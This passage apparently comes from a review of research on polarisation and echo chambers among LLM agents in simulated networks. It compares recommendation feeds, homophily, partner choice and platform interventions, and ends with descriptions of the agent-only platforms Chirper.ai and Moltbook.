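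z = 1 / (1 + 2d)

With one neighbour across the divide, z is a third, whether the agent has two friends in its own camp or twenty.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, tested whether polarisation is independent of the links within camps, using 40 GPT-4.1-mini agents in two opposed camps. They kept the chance of a link between camps at 4% and raised the chance of a link within a camp from 10% to 100%. Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, changed differently over time in each network. The comparison is a little unfair to the older models, because in those models the links within camps do not affect the end state but can affect the speed of change.

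### Discussion partners chosen by opinion

One of the earliest experiments on echo chambers among language-model agents, *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024), used no network. It had 100 agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 discuss whether AI should have human rights. Twenty agents started at each of five stances, from −2 ("absolutely must give") to +2 ("absolutely must not give"). In each of ten turns, every agent read the stances and short reasons of five others, then wrote its own again.

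The program drew the five at random, but with odds that depended on their opinions. For an agent i with a positive stance sᵢ, the weight of agent j was:

weight of j = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(sⱼ − sᵢ)))

Agents with positive or negative stances were more likely to meet partners on their own side who were more extreme than they were, with α setting the strength of this bias, and neutral agents were more likely to meet other neutral ones. If the program samples in proportion to the weights, an agent at +1 in the starting population reads stances that average about +0.57 when α is 0.5, which Ohagi treats as an open discussion, and about +1.05 when α is 1, the closed one. The open setting therefore pulls a moderate agent towards the centre, while the closed setting pushes it slightly outwards.

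The table shows where the 100 agents stood after ten turns, averaged over three trials.

| Model and language | Open discussion | Closed discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 100 "better not to give" | 69 "better not to give", 31 "better to give" |
| GPT-4, English | 99 "must not give" | 55 "must not give", 45 "must give" |
| GPT-3.5, Japanese | 100 "better not to give" | 100 "better not to give" |
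| GPT-4, Japanese | 77 "must not give", 19 "must give" | 57 "must not give", 43 "must give" |

Open groups mostly united on one side, and closed groups mostly split in two. But GPT-3.5 agents discussing in Japanese united in both kinds of group. A regression on their answers suggests this happened because they gave little weight to their own previous stance (0.08) and much more to the average of their partners' stances (0.90). For GPT-4 agents discussing in English, the weights were 0.72 and 0.53. Averaging from an even start should have brought the GPT-3.5 agents to the middle, but it didn't, so the model's default opinion probably played a part too.

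On a second question, whether master's graduates should pursue a doctorate or take a job, the setting mattered less. GPT-4 agents in English split into two extreme camps even in open discussions. The agents in Japanese all became neutral, with both models and in both settings.

The outcome changed easily in further runs with GPT-4. When 60% of the agents began at "better to give", those in open discussions all settled on "must give", the opposite of the original result. Agents told they were stubborn hardly changed their opinions. In groups of ten, Ohagi found that all the agents reached the same opinion at every value of α, because each agent talked with five of the other nine, more than half, and some of those five were bound to disagree with it.

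### A feed of similar opinions

In Ohagi's design, an agent that changes its stance immediately gets a new audience. In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead fixed the links in advance and used a feed to select among an agent's neighbours. Their 50 GPT-4o-mini agents had personas that included age, gender, education and Big Five traits, and their starting beliefs were spread evenly from −2 (opposition) to +2 (support). They compared a small-world network, a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have far more links than the other agents, and a random network, in which every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked.

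The simulation ran for 30 days. Each day, the program showed each agent a random number of opinions from neighbours whose belief was within 2 points of its own. The agent condensed the day's conversations into a short-term memory and added them to a summary of everything it had heard before. It then reflected on both, wrote a new opinion and gave a new belief value.

This is a loose filter. A neutral agent can hear anyone, and an agent at +2 misses only those on the opposing side. The filter spans half the scale, and in Hegselmann and Krause's fully mixed groups a quarter of the scale was enough for everyone to end in one camp.

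Wang, Liu and colleagues used three measures. Polarisation is the variance of beliefs. The neighbour correlation measures how closely an agent's belief matches the average belief of its neighbours. Global disagreement is half the average squared difference between an agent's belief and those of its neighbours, averaged over all agents. The table shows the change in each measure from the first day to the last, with the Friedkin-Johnsen and bounded-confidence models run on the same networks for comparison.

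| Network | Variance, Friedkin-Johnsen | Variance, bounded confidence | Variance, agents | Neighbour correlation, agents | Global disagreement, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | −0.240 | −0.219 | +0.584 | +0.400 | −0.185 |
| Scale-free | −0.227 | +0.238 | +0.584 | +0.670 | −0.471 |
| Random | −0.221 | +0.002 | +0.936 | +0.486 | +0.164 |

The agents' opinions spread apart on all three networks, while opinions in the Friedkin-Johnsen model converged. One agent with a spontaneous personality began with a balanced view of euthanasia, moderately rejected it by day 3 and strongly rejected it by day 8. Its memory by then included a contact's argument about the "inherent value of life". Most other experiments found homogenisation instead. The topic may partly explain the difference, because the researchers chose one that left the language model room for different opinions.

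Wang, Liu and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that small-world and scale-free networks foster echo chambers and random networks resist them. They based it on global disagreement, which rose only on the random network. When neighbours are no more alike than strangers, global disagreement equals the variance. For example, with half the agents at −2 and half at +2, the variance is 4, and global disagreement is also 4 if half of everyone's neighbours are on the other side. If only a tenth are, global disagreement falls to 0.8 while the variance stays at 4. An echo chamber therefore shows up as a gap between the two. The variance outgrew global disagreement by 0.77 on both the small-world and random networks and by 1.06 on the scale-free one. Agents on the random network ended up among like-minded neighbours about as much as those on the small-world network, but in a population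 that was more divided overall.

Echo chambers still formed after the researchers removed the feed. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce the results in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, and came close to the original figures on the scale-free network but not on the other two.

### Recommended friends and recommended posts

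Real platforms recommend both people and posts, which may have different effects because a suggested friend stays in an agent's network, while a recommended post reaches it only once. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared the two in their main experiment. Their 100 agents, mostly on GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4o-mini, discussed remote work for 200 steps and averaged five neighbours each. At every step, one agent wrote a post, and each recipient read it and chose a new stance on an eleven-level scale. The agents had no memory of earlier posts.

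To recommend friends, the program added 200 links before the discussion started, which raised the average number of neighbours from five to nine. To recommend posts, it left the network unchanged and showed each post to four extra agents, so both versions gave agents roughly the same amount of extra reading. The program chose whom to recommend either by the number of shared neighbours or by a score that combined closeness in the network with similarity of opinion.

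Without recommendations, the variance of opinions ended at 0.64. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 (friends recommended by number of shared neighbours) to 0.12 (posts chosen by the combined score). The average distance from neutral rose from 0.80 to about 0.91. Recommending friends by shared neighbours ignores opinions but still raised polarisation, probably because the agents started out with opinions similar to those in their own community.

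Some of the effect came from agents reading more posts. When the researchers stopped each run once agents had received as many posts as in the run without recommendations, the rise in variance shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes produced less polarisation than moderate numbers, perhaps because they reached agents on the other side. The pattern was much the same whether the program recommended friends or posts.

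These feeds were built to favour similar agents. Bin Tareaf, whose feed also mildly favoured an agent's interests, warns that this choice could itself create echo chambers.

### Homophily and the model's response

In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau and colleagues tested the effect of the network alone by varying how much two opposing camps mixed and keeping everything else the same. They used 100 agents running on Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 3 4B. The agents debated the statement that the rebuilt Ship of Theseus is still the same ship. One camp began at "strongly agree" (6) and the other at "strongly disagree" (0).

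The program builds each network one agent at a time. A homophily setting, h, ranges from 0, where newcomers link only to the other camp, to 1, where they link only to their own. A newcomer's chance of linking to an agent is proportional to that agent's number of links, multiplied by h if the two are in the same camp and by 1 − h if they are not. At h = 0.75, a newcomer is as likely to link to an agent of its own camp with 4 links as to an opponent with 12. The researchers used h = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and ran each setup ten times.

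In each of 100 rounds, every agent hears an argument from one randomly chosen neighbour. The agent moves one step closer to the neighbour's opinion if it accepts the argument, one step away if it rejects it, and not at all if it ignores it. After a rejection, the neighbour also judges the agent's reply and may move by the same rule. Nothing changes if the two already hold the same opinion, and no agent can move beyond the ends of the scale.

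All agents start at the ends of the opinion scale, so at first rejection has no effect and only acceptance can change opinions. The prompt is also slightly confusing because it describes the third option as "'IGNORE' your original opinion". An agent could read this as a change of mind, but the program counts it as no change.

When the two camps were equally large, the outcomes were as follows.

| Homophily | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 4B, told its neighbours' opinions |
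|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.25 | Mostly "agree" or "mildly agree", after a rapid shift in the first 20 rounds | Two camps, unchanged | Shift towards agreement |
| 0.5 | Same direction, but slower and more variable | Two camps, unchanged | Most "strongly agree", with a large opposing minority |
| 0.75 | Same direction, but slower and more variable | Two camps, unchanged | Both extremes remain |
| 1 | Several opinions side by side | Two camps, unchanged | Two camps, unchanged |

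Llama agents that met the other side moved towards agreeing with the statement, as the agents in the earlier Ship of Theseus experiments mostly did. With complete homophily the camps didn't merge, but many agents drifted to positions in between. Two completely separate and unanimous camps could never change under the rules, so the drift suggests that a few links joined the camps, perhaps among the first agents placed in the network.

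Gemma agents hardly changed their opinions at any level of homophily, even when every neighbour they heard was an opponent. They began to move only when the researchers added a line to the prompt giving the distribution of opinions among the agent's neighbours. With that line, a disagreeing Gemma agent moved towards an agreeing opponent nearly every time if most of its neighbours were closer to the opponent's view, but rarely if they were evenly split. Llama agents also moved more readily with their neighbours' support, but often changed their minds without it.

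The two influences acted together when the groups were unequal, with a minority of 30 or 10 agents starting at "strongly agree". At h = 0, even ten agreeing Llama agents drew the population over to "agree". This is partly because newcomers link only to the other camp, so the few minority agents become hubs and each of the 90 disagreeing agents at first hears from nobody who shares its view. Homophily of 0.25 or more kept this population mostly on the disagreeing side. When Llama agents also knew their neighbours' opinions, the ten won the others over at every homophily level up to 0.75. With Gemma they did so only at h = 0, and only when agents had that information.

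For both Llama and Gemma, an agent's chance of moving towards the other side in a round is roughly the share of its neighbours who disagree with it, multiplied by its chance of accepting a disagreeing argument, which depends on the language model. If 40% of the neighbours disagree and the agent accepts half of their arguments, the chance is 20%. It is zero if no neighbour disagrees, which is nearly the case for Llama at full homophily. It is also zero if the agent never accepts a disagreeing argument, as with Gemma at every level of homophily. The classical models leave out the chance of acceptance or fix it in advance, so only the network and the starting opinions can change the outcome.

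Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measured something like this second factor for three models by giving agents single posts about remote work. Agents were most likely to change their stance when the author's stance was 0.4 to 0.6 away from theirs on a scale from −1 to +1. When the two were at opposite ends, the chance fell to 17% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 24% for GPT-4o-mini and 8% for GPT-4.1-mini. These models behaved as if they had a soft confidence bound. The bound may not be general, because the equations that Probine and colleagues fitted to smaller models on other topics showed no such effect once they included a default opinion. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues added a dismissive sentence to a post without changing its position, the share of disagreeing readers who moved towards the author fell from 53% to 27%.

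The network sometimes has a clearer effect when agents have no arguments to weigh. In the naming game, large groups of Llama agents fail to settle on a common word for some pairs. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that only the two network types in which agents had the most equal numbers of links helped such groups agree on "young" or "old". The effect disappeared when the researchers kept each agent's number of links the same but changed its neighbours during the game. For "more" and "less", almost no network helped.

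The evidence on homophily is limited because Cau and colleagues used a single question in one wording, two small models and one network for each level of homophily. With only one network per level, they couldn't measure how much results vary between networks at the same level. They also didn't test a version without the rule that rejection pushes an agent away. Llama and Gemma differed enough that a result about networks from one model may not hold for another, and the study doesn't show which of the two is typical.

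### Attempts to break echo chambers

If agents stay apart because they have too little contact with other views, an obvious remedy is to show them those views. *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) compared three remedies on HiSim, a simulated Twitter with 1,000 users taken from real social movements. GPT-3.5 agents played the 300 most influential and active users, and classical opinion models handled the other 700 to save money. The researchers measured echo chambers by how similar an agent's posts were to those of the accounts it followed. This similarity mostly rose during the simulations of the #MeToo movement and the protests over Roe v. Wade.

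Similar posts are weak evidence of an echo chamber here. All the agents ran on the same model and discussed the same event, and the GPT-3.5 agents struggled to write posts that did not support the movement. Their posts could become more alike even if no agent was shut off from other opinions.

In the #MeToo simulation, the researchers tried showing agents opposing opinions, showing them neutral ones, and opening a public space where they could debate under shared hashtags. The table gives the average similarity between what agents wrote and what they read, and the average toxicity of their posts.

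| Remedy | Similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing opinions | 0.855 | 0.143 |
| Neutral opinions | 0.858 | 0.130 |
| Public debate | 0.896 | 0.116 |

Mou and colleagues report that all three remedies reduced echo chambers. The comparison includes no score for the simulation without a remedy, so it ranks the remedies but does not show how much effect each one had. The opposing-opinions remedy left the least similarity and the most toxicity, while public debate left the most similarity and the least toxicity.

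Wang, Liu and colleagues later tried two related remedies on their scale-free network. With the active nudge, an agent that takes a polarised position sees the view of a user who holds the opposite one. With the passive nudge, it sees a general, neutral reminder, such as "Issues are rarely black and white". Both nudges reduced the number of agents at the extremes, the variance of beliefs and the correlation between neighbours. With mitigation, the agent that had come to reject euthanasia strongly still voiced concerns, but it weighed them against compassionate arguments and never rejected euthanasia outright. Its opinion changed on day 5 instead of day 3.

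The passive nudge's success is hard to interpret because a reminder to keep an open mind works much like an instruction in the prompt. Other experiments have shown that agents readily follow instructions to be stubborn or biased, so the nudge may have worked only because GPT-4o-mini follows instructions. A researcher could check this by placing the same sentence in the persona and comparing the results.

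The active nudge depends more on how the agent responds to an argument, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found that agents sometimes respond by moving further towards their own side. This happened after a single post from the opposing side in 27% of cases on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 31% on GPT-4.1-mini and 40% on GPT-4o-mini, the model on which the active nudge had worked. The results may differ because their agents read one post without any memory, while the nudged agents reflected each evening on a summary of everything they had heard. No experiment has yet compared the same nudge with and without memory.

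Public debate has had the least direct follow-up of the remedies. The closest comparison is Cau and colleagues' well-mixed networks, where agents constantly met others with opposing views. Llama agents gave up their extreme positions within 20 rounds, but Gemma agents that didn't know their neighbours' opinions kept theirs for all 100 rounds.

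## Echo chambers among agents that choose whom to follow

When agents can choose their contacts, they connect to others who agree with them. They then hear mostly agreement, which gives them less reason to move towards the other side, and the two effects reinforce each other. On a fixed, mixed network, agents keep hearing opposing arguments, and one side often disappears, as it did in about half of Fadel and colleagues' discussions. If agents can drop the contacts who make those arguments, both sides can survive in separate camps.

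In the Friedkin-Johnsen example from the previous section, two camps start at −1 and +1 and settle at −0.14 and +0.14 when each agent has three neighbours in the other camp. If agents then replace opposing neighbours with ones from their own camp, the camps move apart again, to ±0.20 with two opposing neighbours left, ±0.33 with one, and ±1 with none. In the DeGroot model, where nothing ties agents to their starting opinions, agents that average faster than they change contacts agree before they can separate. If they change contacts faster, they can split into groups that permanently lose contact.

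### Agents that choose their conversation partners

Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, studied both processes together. In most of their simulations, 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents discussed one issue: party loyalty, gun control or a ban on abortion. Each agent had one of five positions from left to right, but no age, job or history. At the start, 40% were neutral, 20% leaned moderately to each side and 10% held each extreme position. Each agent had about four contacts, whose opinions were random.

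In each step, an agent writes a short message defending its position. It then reads another agent's position and message. When prompted, it says whether it would enjoy continuing to share its thoughts with that person. If it says no, the program assigns it a random new partner. The agent writes a message to persuade its partner, reads what its own contacts have sent, and picks one of the five positions again.

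After about 40 steps, the share of neutral agents fell from 40% to 22.5% on party loyalty, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control. Most of the other agents were on the left, and a smaller camp was on the right. The share of conversations between agents of the same camp rose from a little under a fifth, about what random mixing gives, to between 48.5% and 88.3%, depending on the issue.

The tilt to the left came from the model. When the researchers paired agents that already agreed and let them talk once, some right-leaning agents switched to the left after hearing an argument for their own side, while no left-leaning agent switched to the right. In runs on Llama-3, the agents tilted to the right instead. These agents were drifting towards a default opinion, like those in the earlier experiments.

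To counter the drift, Piao and colleagues had agents check whether each message or change of opinion fitted their position and what they had read, and try again if it didn't. With this check, the left and right camps ended up about equal in size. The researchers conclude that the polarisation comes from interaction between the agents and not from the model's bias.

However, the check may do more than remove bias. At the opinion stage, it tells the agent that it has been persuaded to change its standpoint and asks it to reconsider whether the change is "plausible and valid". This discourages changes of mind in general, much like an instruction to be stubborn. More than 60% of opinion updates failed the check at least once. The balanced camps may therefore be partly due to agents having become harder to persuade.

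The comparison with other networks is stronger evidence that chosen ties matter. When the researchers fixed each agent's original contacts, or gave it random partners every time, one side grew to about 75% of the population and balanced camps did not form. That is still well short of a consensus, so the difference is one of degree.

Results at a lower temperature support the same conclusion. At 0.5 instead of the usual 1, the agents replaced only 1.32% of their ties per step, less than half the normal rate. They sorted themselves less, and their opinions became less extreme. They also changed their opinions slightly less often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

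Letting agents choose their partners preserved disagreement on some topics but not others. When the agents discussed whether the earth is flat, all of them strongly rejected the idea within ten steps. On the political issues, camps formed even when 80% of the agents began neutral and none began at either extreme. The outcome was similar across different starting networks.

### Piao and colleagues' attempts to undo the camps

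Piao and colleagues define the level of polarisation as the average distance of agents' opinions from neutral on a scale from −2 to +2. It is 0.8 at the start of the main simulations. Because it measures only how extreme opinions are, it doesn't distinguish a group split into two opposing camps from a group that agrees. For example, the flat-earth group would have the maximum score of 2 even though every agent is at the same end of the scale.

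By this measure, agents became more extreme after hearing from more radical agents on their own side. Contact with the opposing side did not reliably make them more moderate, and it made only about 1% to 2% of agents more extreme (a backfire effect). The researchers also instructed some agents to show selective exposure (seeking out agreeable contacts) or confirmation bias. The more agents had either trait, the more extreme the population became. This result mainly confirms that the agents follow such instructions, as Chuang and colleagues' agents did.

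The researchers then intervened for five steps in a population that had already split over party loyalty. Telling agents that they did not have confirmation bias reduced the average distance from neutral by 11.8%. Adding an influencer who sent everyone neutral messages reduced it by 8.8%. Letting agents hear only from moderate opponents reduced it by about 2%. Random partners also helped, but only agents on the right became more moderate, as a left-leaning default would produce.

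Telling agents not to prefer like-minded contacts had little effect, for a reason that lies in the design. Each agent decides only whether to keep talking to its present partner. By step 35, most partners were like-minded already, and an agent that has no objection to anyone says yes to all of them. After this intervention the network stopped changing altogether. A person told to seek out other views would presumably go and look for some, but these agents had no way to do that. (The paper's supplement lists this intervention among the most effective in one passage and calls it the least effective in another.)

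In a related experiment, agents read about an invented study that linked open-mindedness to success in life, then explained why the link might exist. This lesson alone reduced extremity by only about 1%, because most agents rarely met anyone who disagreed. When the researchers also replaced the agents' contacts with opponents, agents that had received the lesson moderated their views more than agents that met opponents without it.

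### When the network starts out divided

Agents that choose their contacts do not always form camps. In *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), agents discussed COVID-19 vaccines and changed both their opinions and their ties. Agents on ChatGPT split into opposing clusters, but agents on Gemini moved towards a shared positive view. A likely reason appears in the team's later paper, *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (Gu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Gemini often wrote neutral or even supportive posts when the prompt called for a firm opponent of vaccination, which would keep an opposing camp from lasting.

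For their main experiments, the researchers therefore dropped numerical opinions and gave each agent the past posts of a real user. The posts came from three datasets, two from X (on COVID-19 vaccination and the war in Ukraine) and one from Bluesky (on the 2024 US election). Each simulation began with the real network of about 1,000 very active users. At each of 2,000 steps, one agent read part of its feed and wrote a new post. With probability p, it then dropped one contact and chose a new one from five candidates, so the number of ties stayed the same.

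The measure they used most is modularity, the share of ties inside communities minus the share expected by chance. The communities are identified from the pattern of ties, without using the users' opinions. On the vaccine data, the five language models missed the real network's modularity by 0.026 to 0.029 on average, compared with 0.064 for an older equation-based simulation. Individual changes of opinion were much harder to reproduce. Among users who changed their stance, the models got the new one right in 34% to 46% of cases, depending on the model and data, compared with about 33% for random changes.

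Modularity in the vaccine network fell faster at higher values of p, so more frequent changes of contact weakened the communities. Among Piao and colleagues' agents, such changes seem to have strengthened the camps. The starting points probably explain the difference. The vaccine network was already strongly divided at the start, and agents chose each new contact from five random strangers, so many new ties led out of an agent's community even if the agent chose the most agreeable stranger. In a population that starts out fully mixed, the same preference can only increase sorting.

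Gu and colleagues also varied how the simulated platform picked the five candidates. They compared the resulting modularity with what they call stance polarisation, the gap between the share of posts for vaccination and the share against. That name is misleading because the gap measures how one-sided the discussion is, so it is labelled that way in the table. If 80% of posts are in favour and 10% against, the gap is 0.7, while an even split between two hostile camps gives 0.

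| Suggested contacts | Final modularity | One-sidedness, compared with random suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the most similar posts | 0.745 | Somewhat lower, but unstable |
| Friends of friends | 0.711 | Clearly higher |
| Users with the least similar posts | 0.694 | Slightly lower |
| Random users | 0.689 | – |
| Users furthest away in the network | 0.679 | Clearly lower |

Gu and colleagues interpret the last row as a way to reduce polarisation. Because the majority favoured vaccination from the start, the result is also consistent with the minority losing less support during the discussion. In the first row, suggesting similar users produced the most separate communities without making opinion more one-sided, so the two outcomes need not occur together.

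The choice of contacts also depended on the model. When the researchers gave all five models the same sequence of decisions, any two models agreed on whom to drop in 58% to 74% of cases. They agreed on whom to add in only about half, compared with the 20% expected by chance with five candidates. Both choices matched in about 30% of cases.

### What agents look for in a contact

Agents that discuss a single issue know little about each other except their opinions, so they unsurprisingly sort by opinion. *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) compares politics with six other attributes: gender, age, education, ethnicity, religious practice and socio-economic status. The study collected more than a million decisions from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3 Haiku.

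In the main simulations, a network grows from four members to 350. Each newcomer sees 50 randomly chosen members and picks three to connect to. The prompt states one of the newcomer's attributes, such as a political leaning of "liberal", and lists the same type of attribute and the number of connections for each of the 50. The members never talk and their attributes never change, so any sorting comes only from their choice of contacts.

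The agents sorted themselves most strongly by political orientation and least by gender and education. For most attributes, at least 80% of ties joined two agents of the same kind, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. With GPT-4o-mini, assortativity (0 for random ties, 1 for complete sorting) was close to 1 for almost every attribute. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest average, mostly because its agents sorted weakly by gender, though they sorted strongly by politics.

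The remaining ties were often lopsided. Agents described as male chose female contacts more often than the reverse, so female agents ended up with more connections than male ones. Agents without a college degree chose graduates more often than graduates chose them.

When the prompt listed only each member's number of connections, the agents mostly picked the best-connected members. This preference for popularity is stronger than in the standard model of growing networks, where a newcomer's chance of linking to a member is proportional to that member's number of connections. Adding an attribute to the prompt weakened the preference, so the agents were weighing popularity against similarity.

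Each newcomer had one label and one number for every member, whereas a person joining a network may know members' jokes, hobbies or friends. The experiment shows how strongly a label can affect the choice of whom to follow when agents have almost no other information. It probably overstates how much the same label would matter among many others.

### A platform with posts, reposts and follows

Larooij and Törnberg gave their agents more information and a setting closer to a real platform. Their simulation has 500 users and runs for 10,000 steps, mostly on GPT-4o-mini. A language model expanded each survey persona into a biography with a job and detailed hobbies. Users who write a post choose from ten news headlines. After reposting a post, a user reads its author's biography and decides whether to follow them.

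Users never change party, so the feedback comes from changes in who follows whom. Half of a user's timeline consists of posts and reposts from the accounts it follows. The reposts introduce it to new authors, whom it may then repost and follow. Larooij and Törnberg argue that reposting therefore both spreads a post and builds the network that determines what users see next.

The E-I index averaged −0.84 over the five runs (range −0.74 to −0.89), which means about 92% of ties were inside a party. A community-detection program that used only the pattern of ties found groups that closely matched the parties.

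Attention was very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and approaches 1 if one person has them all, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts.

The third result is much weaker. More partisan users tended to have slightly more followers (correlation 0.11) and reposts (0.09). Larooij and Törnberg connect this to the "social media prism", sociologist Chris Bail's term for the way platforms make politics look more extreme than it is. But a correlation of 0.11 explains only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs the correlation was 0.01.

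Runs on Llama-3.2-8B and DeepSeek-R1 gave the same qualitative patterns.

### Six changes to the platform

Larooij and Törnberg then changed the platform in six ways that other researchers had proposed. Four changed how the platform chose the five posts from accounts a user did not follow, but not the other half of the timeline. The other two hid information about other users. The table gives averages over five runs. The follow rate is the share of decisions about an author that ended in a follow.

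| Version | Followers of the most-followed user | Follow rate | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 203 | 73.6% | – |
| Newest posts first | 56 | 69.5% | Much less inequality, stronger link between extremity and reach |
| Fewer popular posts | 132 | 74.2% | Somewhat less inequality |
| More posts from the other party | 188 | 77.1% | Almost none |
| More "bridging" posts | 168 | 64.3% | Slightly less sorting by party, weaker link between extremity and reach, slightly more inequality |
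| No follower or repost counts | 190 | 81.5% | More follows and reposts |
| No biographies | 192 | 68.5% | Almost none |

The chronological feed, which showed the newest posts first, reduced inequality the most. The Gini coefficient fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, because popularity no longer made posts more visible. Party sorting stayed about the same, and extreme users' advantage grew. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more in an otherwise neutral feed, but they did not test this explanation.

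The bridging version used a Google tool to score posts for qualities such as empathy and reasoning, and moved high-scoring posts up. This was the only change that noticeably reduced sorting by party, but it moved the E-I index only from −0.84 to −0.74. The share of ties inside a party fell from 92% to about 87%. One run of the unchanged platform had also reached −0.74, so the improvement was no larger than the difference between some runs of the same design. The bridging feed considerably weakened the link between extremity and reach, but it also concentrated attention on the few posts that scored well.

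Showing users more posts from the other party did almost nothing, because they went on reposting their own side. Hiding follower and repost counts made users follow more people, probably because they had used the counts to judge who was worth following. But it left the inequality largely intact. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents picked popular contacts when they could see the counts. On this platform, popularity also affects what the feed shows, and the feed keeps showing the same posts when the counts are hidden.

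Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems do not depend on recommendation algorithms and may come from networks that grow through emotional, reactive sharing. Their results support this better for party sorting than for inequality. The original platform uses a simple recommendation algorithm that fills half of each timeline with popular posts from strangers. When the chronological feed replaced it, users still sorted themselves by party, but much of the inequality disappeared.

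### From the simulated platform to a real one

The biographies themselves may produce the result. If a biography reveals someone's party, an agent that imitates partisan Americans has an easy reason to follow or ignore that person. GPT-4o-mini, which ran the main simulations, also had the strongest preference of any model for similar contacts in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's test.

Hiding the biographies, however, changed little. This may be because users on the original platform followed the author in roughly three out of four cases, so the decision to follow filtered out relatively few people. Most of the sorting probably happened one step earlier, when users decided what to repost. Posts can reveal an author's politics even without a biography, since agents with partisan personas wrote them about the news.

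The persona that each agent acts on is a better candidate, since it mattered far more than the public profile in the experiments by Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos. In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) had found the same on a version of the platform that promotes posts from the other party. Even there, almost none of the ties formed by agents with full personas crossed party lines, compared with 20% to 33% of ties among real Twitter users.

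Removing the private statements also made the correlation between partisanship and reposts much smaller. Part of the "prism" in the original simulation may therefore come from personas that specified whom agents should love and hate.

This weakens the case for drawing conclusions about platform design. An intervention can fail in the simulation because the platform's structure prevents it from working, as Larooij and Törnberg suggest, or because the agents have instructions that no feed could overcome. The out-party feed failed with full personas, but there were noticeably more ties across party lines under the same feed when the personas were milder. Running all six interventions with milder personas would show which ones still fail.

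Larooij and Törnberg are more cautious when describing their model than when arguing about real platforms. They wanted a minimal environment that reproduces well-known patterns so they could look for the mechanisms behind them, and did not try to match real data precisely. They made the interventions more extreme than any company would, and treat the effects as upper limits on what a real platform could achieve. They did not model whether users would enjoy the changed platform or leave it. They call their findings a starting point for further inquiry and list the difficulty of checking such models against real data as a limitation, which they discuss in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

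The upper limit holds only if people respond to a change in the feed no more strongly than the agents do. Agents with rigid party loyalties could respond less than people do, and the simulation would then underestimate the effect a feed can have.

Li and colleagues tested which changes to a feed make users engage most with reliable news. Their agents had an age, a gender and an education level, but no assigned politics. With an ordinary feed, an agent liked, shared, commented on or followed news about 0.03 times per step. Adding two news posts at random positions raised this to 0.23, and putting the same two posts near the top of the feed raised it to 1.62. The researchers found that the effect of adding news went in the same direction as in a field experiment on people.

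They had no such comparison for moving the posts to the top, which had by far the largest effect. The model reads all 40 posts in a single prompt and chooses all its actions at once, so its preference for the first few may partly reflect how language models read lists. Li and colleagues propose a trial with people as the next step, which could show whether this change works as well outside the simulation.

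## Social platforms populated by AI agents

Outside the laboratory, agents interact on social platforms where nobody sets the question, assigns starting opinions or stops the discussion after ten rounds. Researchers have studied two of these platforms in detail. On Chirper.ai, the writing of agents that followed each other grew more similar over a year. On Moltbook, posts stayed varied and agents barely influenced one another, which seems to contradict the loss of diversity found in controlled experiments.

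### How the two platforms work

Chirper.ai resembles X, but all its users are language-model agents, called Chirpers. Records of their activity go back to April 2023. Most Chirpers start with a persona, or backstory, averaging about 190 tokens (words or parts of words). The program then repeatedly offers each agent a list of actions, such as posting, searching the web, replying or following, and the agent picks one. Each Chirper has a memory of its own past posts and actions, and no human intervenes after the start.

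Moltbook works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called submolts. It opened in late January 2026. According to Techzine, its founder, Matt Schlicht, built it in a single weekend by having AI write the code. Its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer and can connect it to models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

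According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent joins Moltbook by sending a single request to the website, and its owner confirms the registration by email and with a post on X. The agent's instructions, kept in a file, are to download a checklist from Moltbook at regular intervals and carry it out, for example by reading the feed, commenting or writing a post. Moltbook shortened the interval from a few hours to 30 minutes on 5 February.

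Moltbook sets each agent's routine, but the owner chooses the model and the personality file and can tell the agent to post at any time. In the platform's first days, a security flaw let people post under any agent's name, as Ning Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion*.

It is unclear how many people control the agents. Ning Li cites the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who looked only at agents with public profiles, found 106,916 owners' accounts on X, nearly all with only one agent. But 71% of these X accounts had the default picture and no biography, so one person could have opened several.

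Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced on 10 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Moltbook. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune the next day, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026), confirmed the purchase. Moltbook's team was to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Most of the research on Moltbook covers its first six weeks, before the purchase.

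### A year on Chirper.ai

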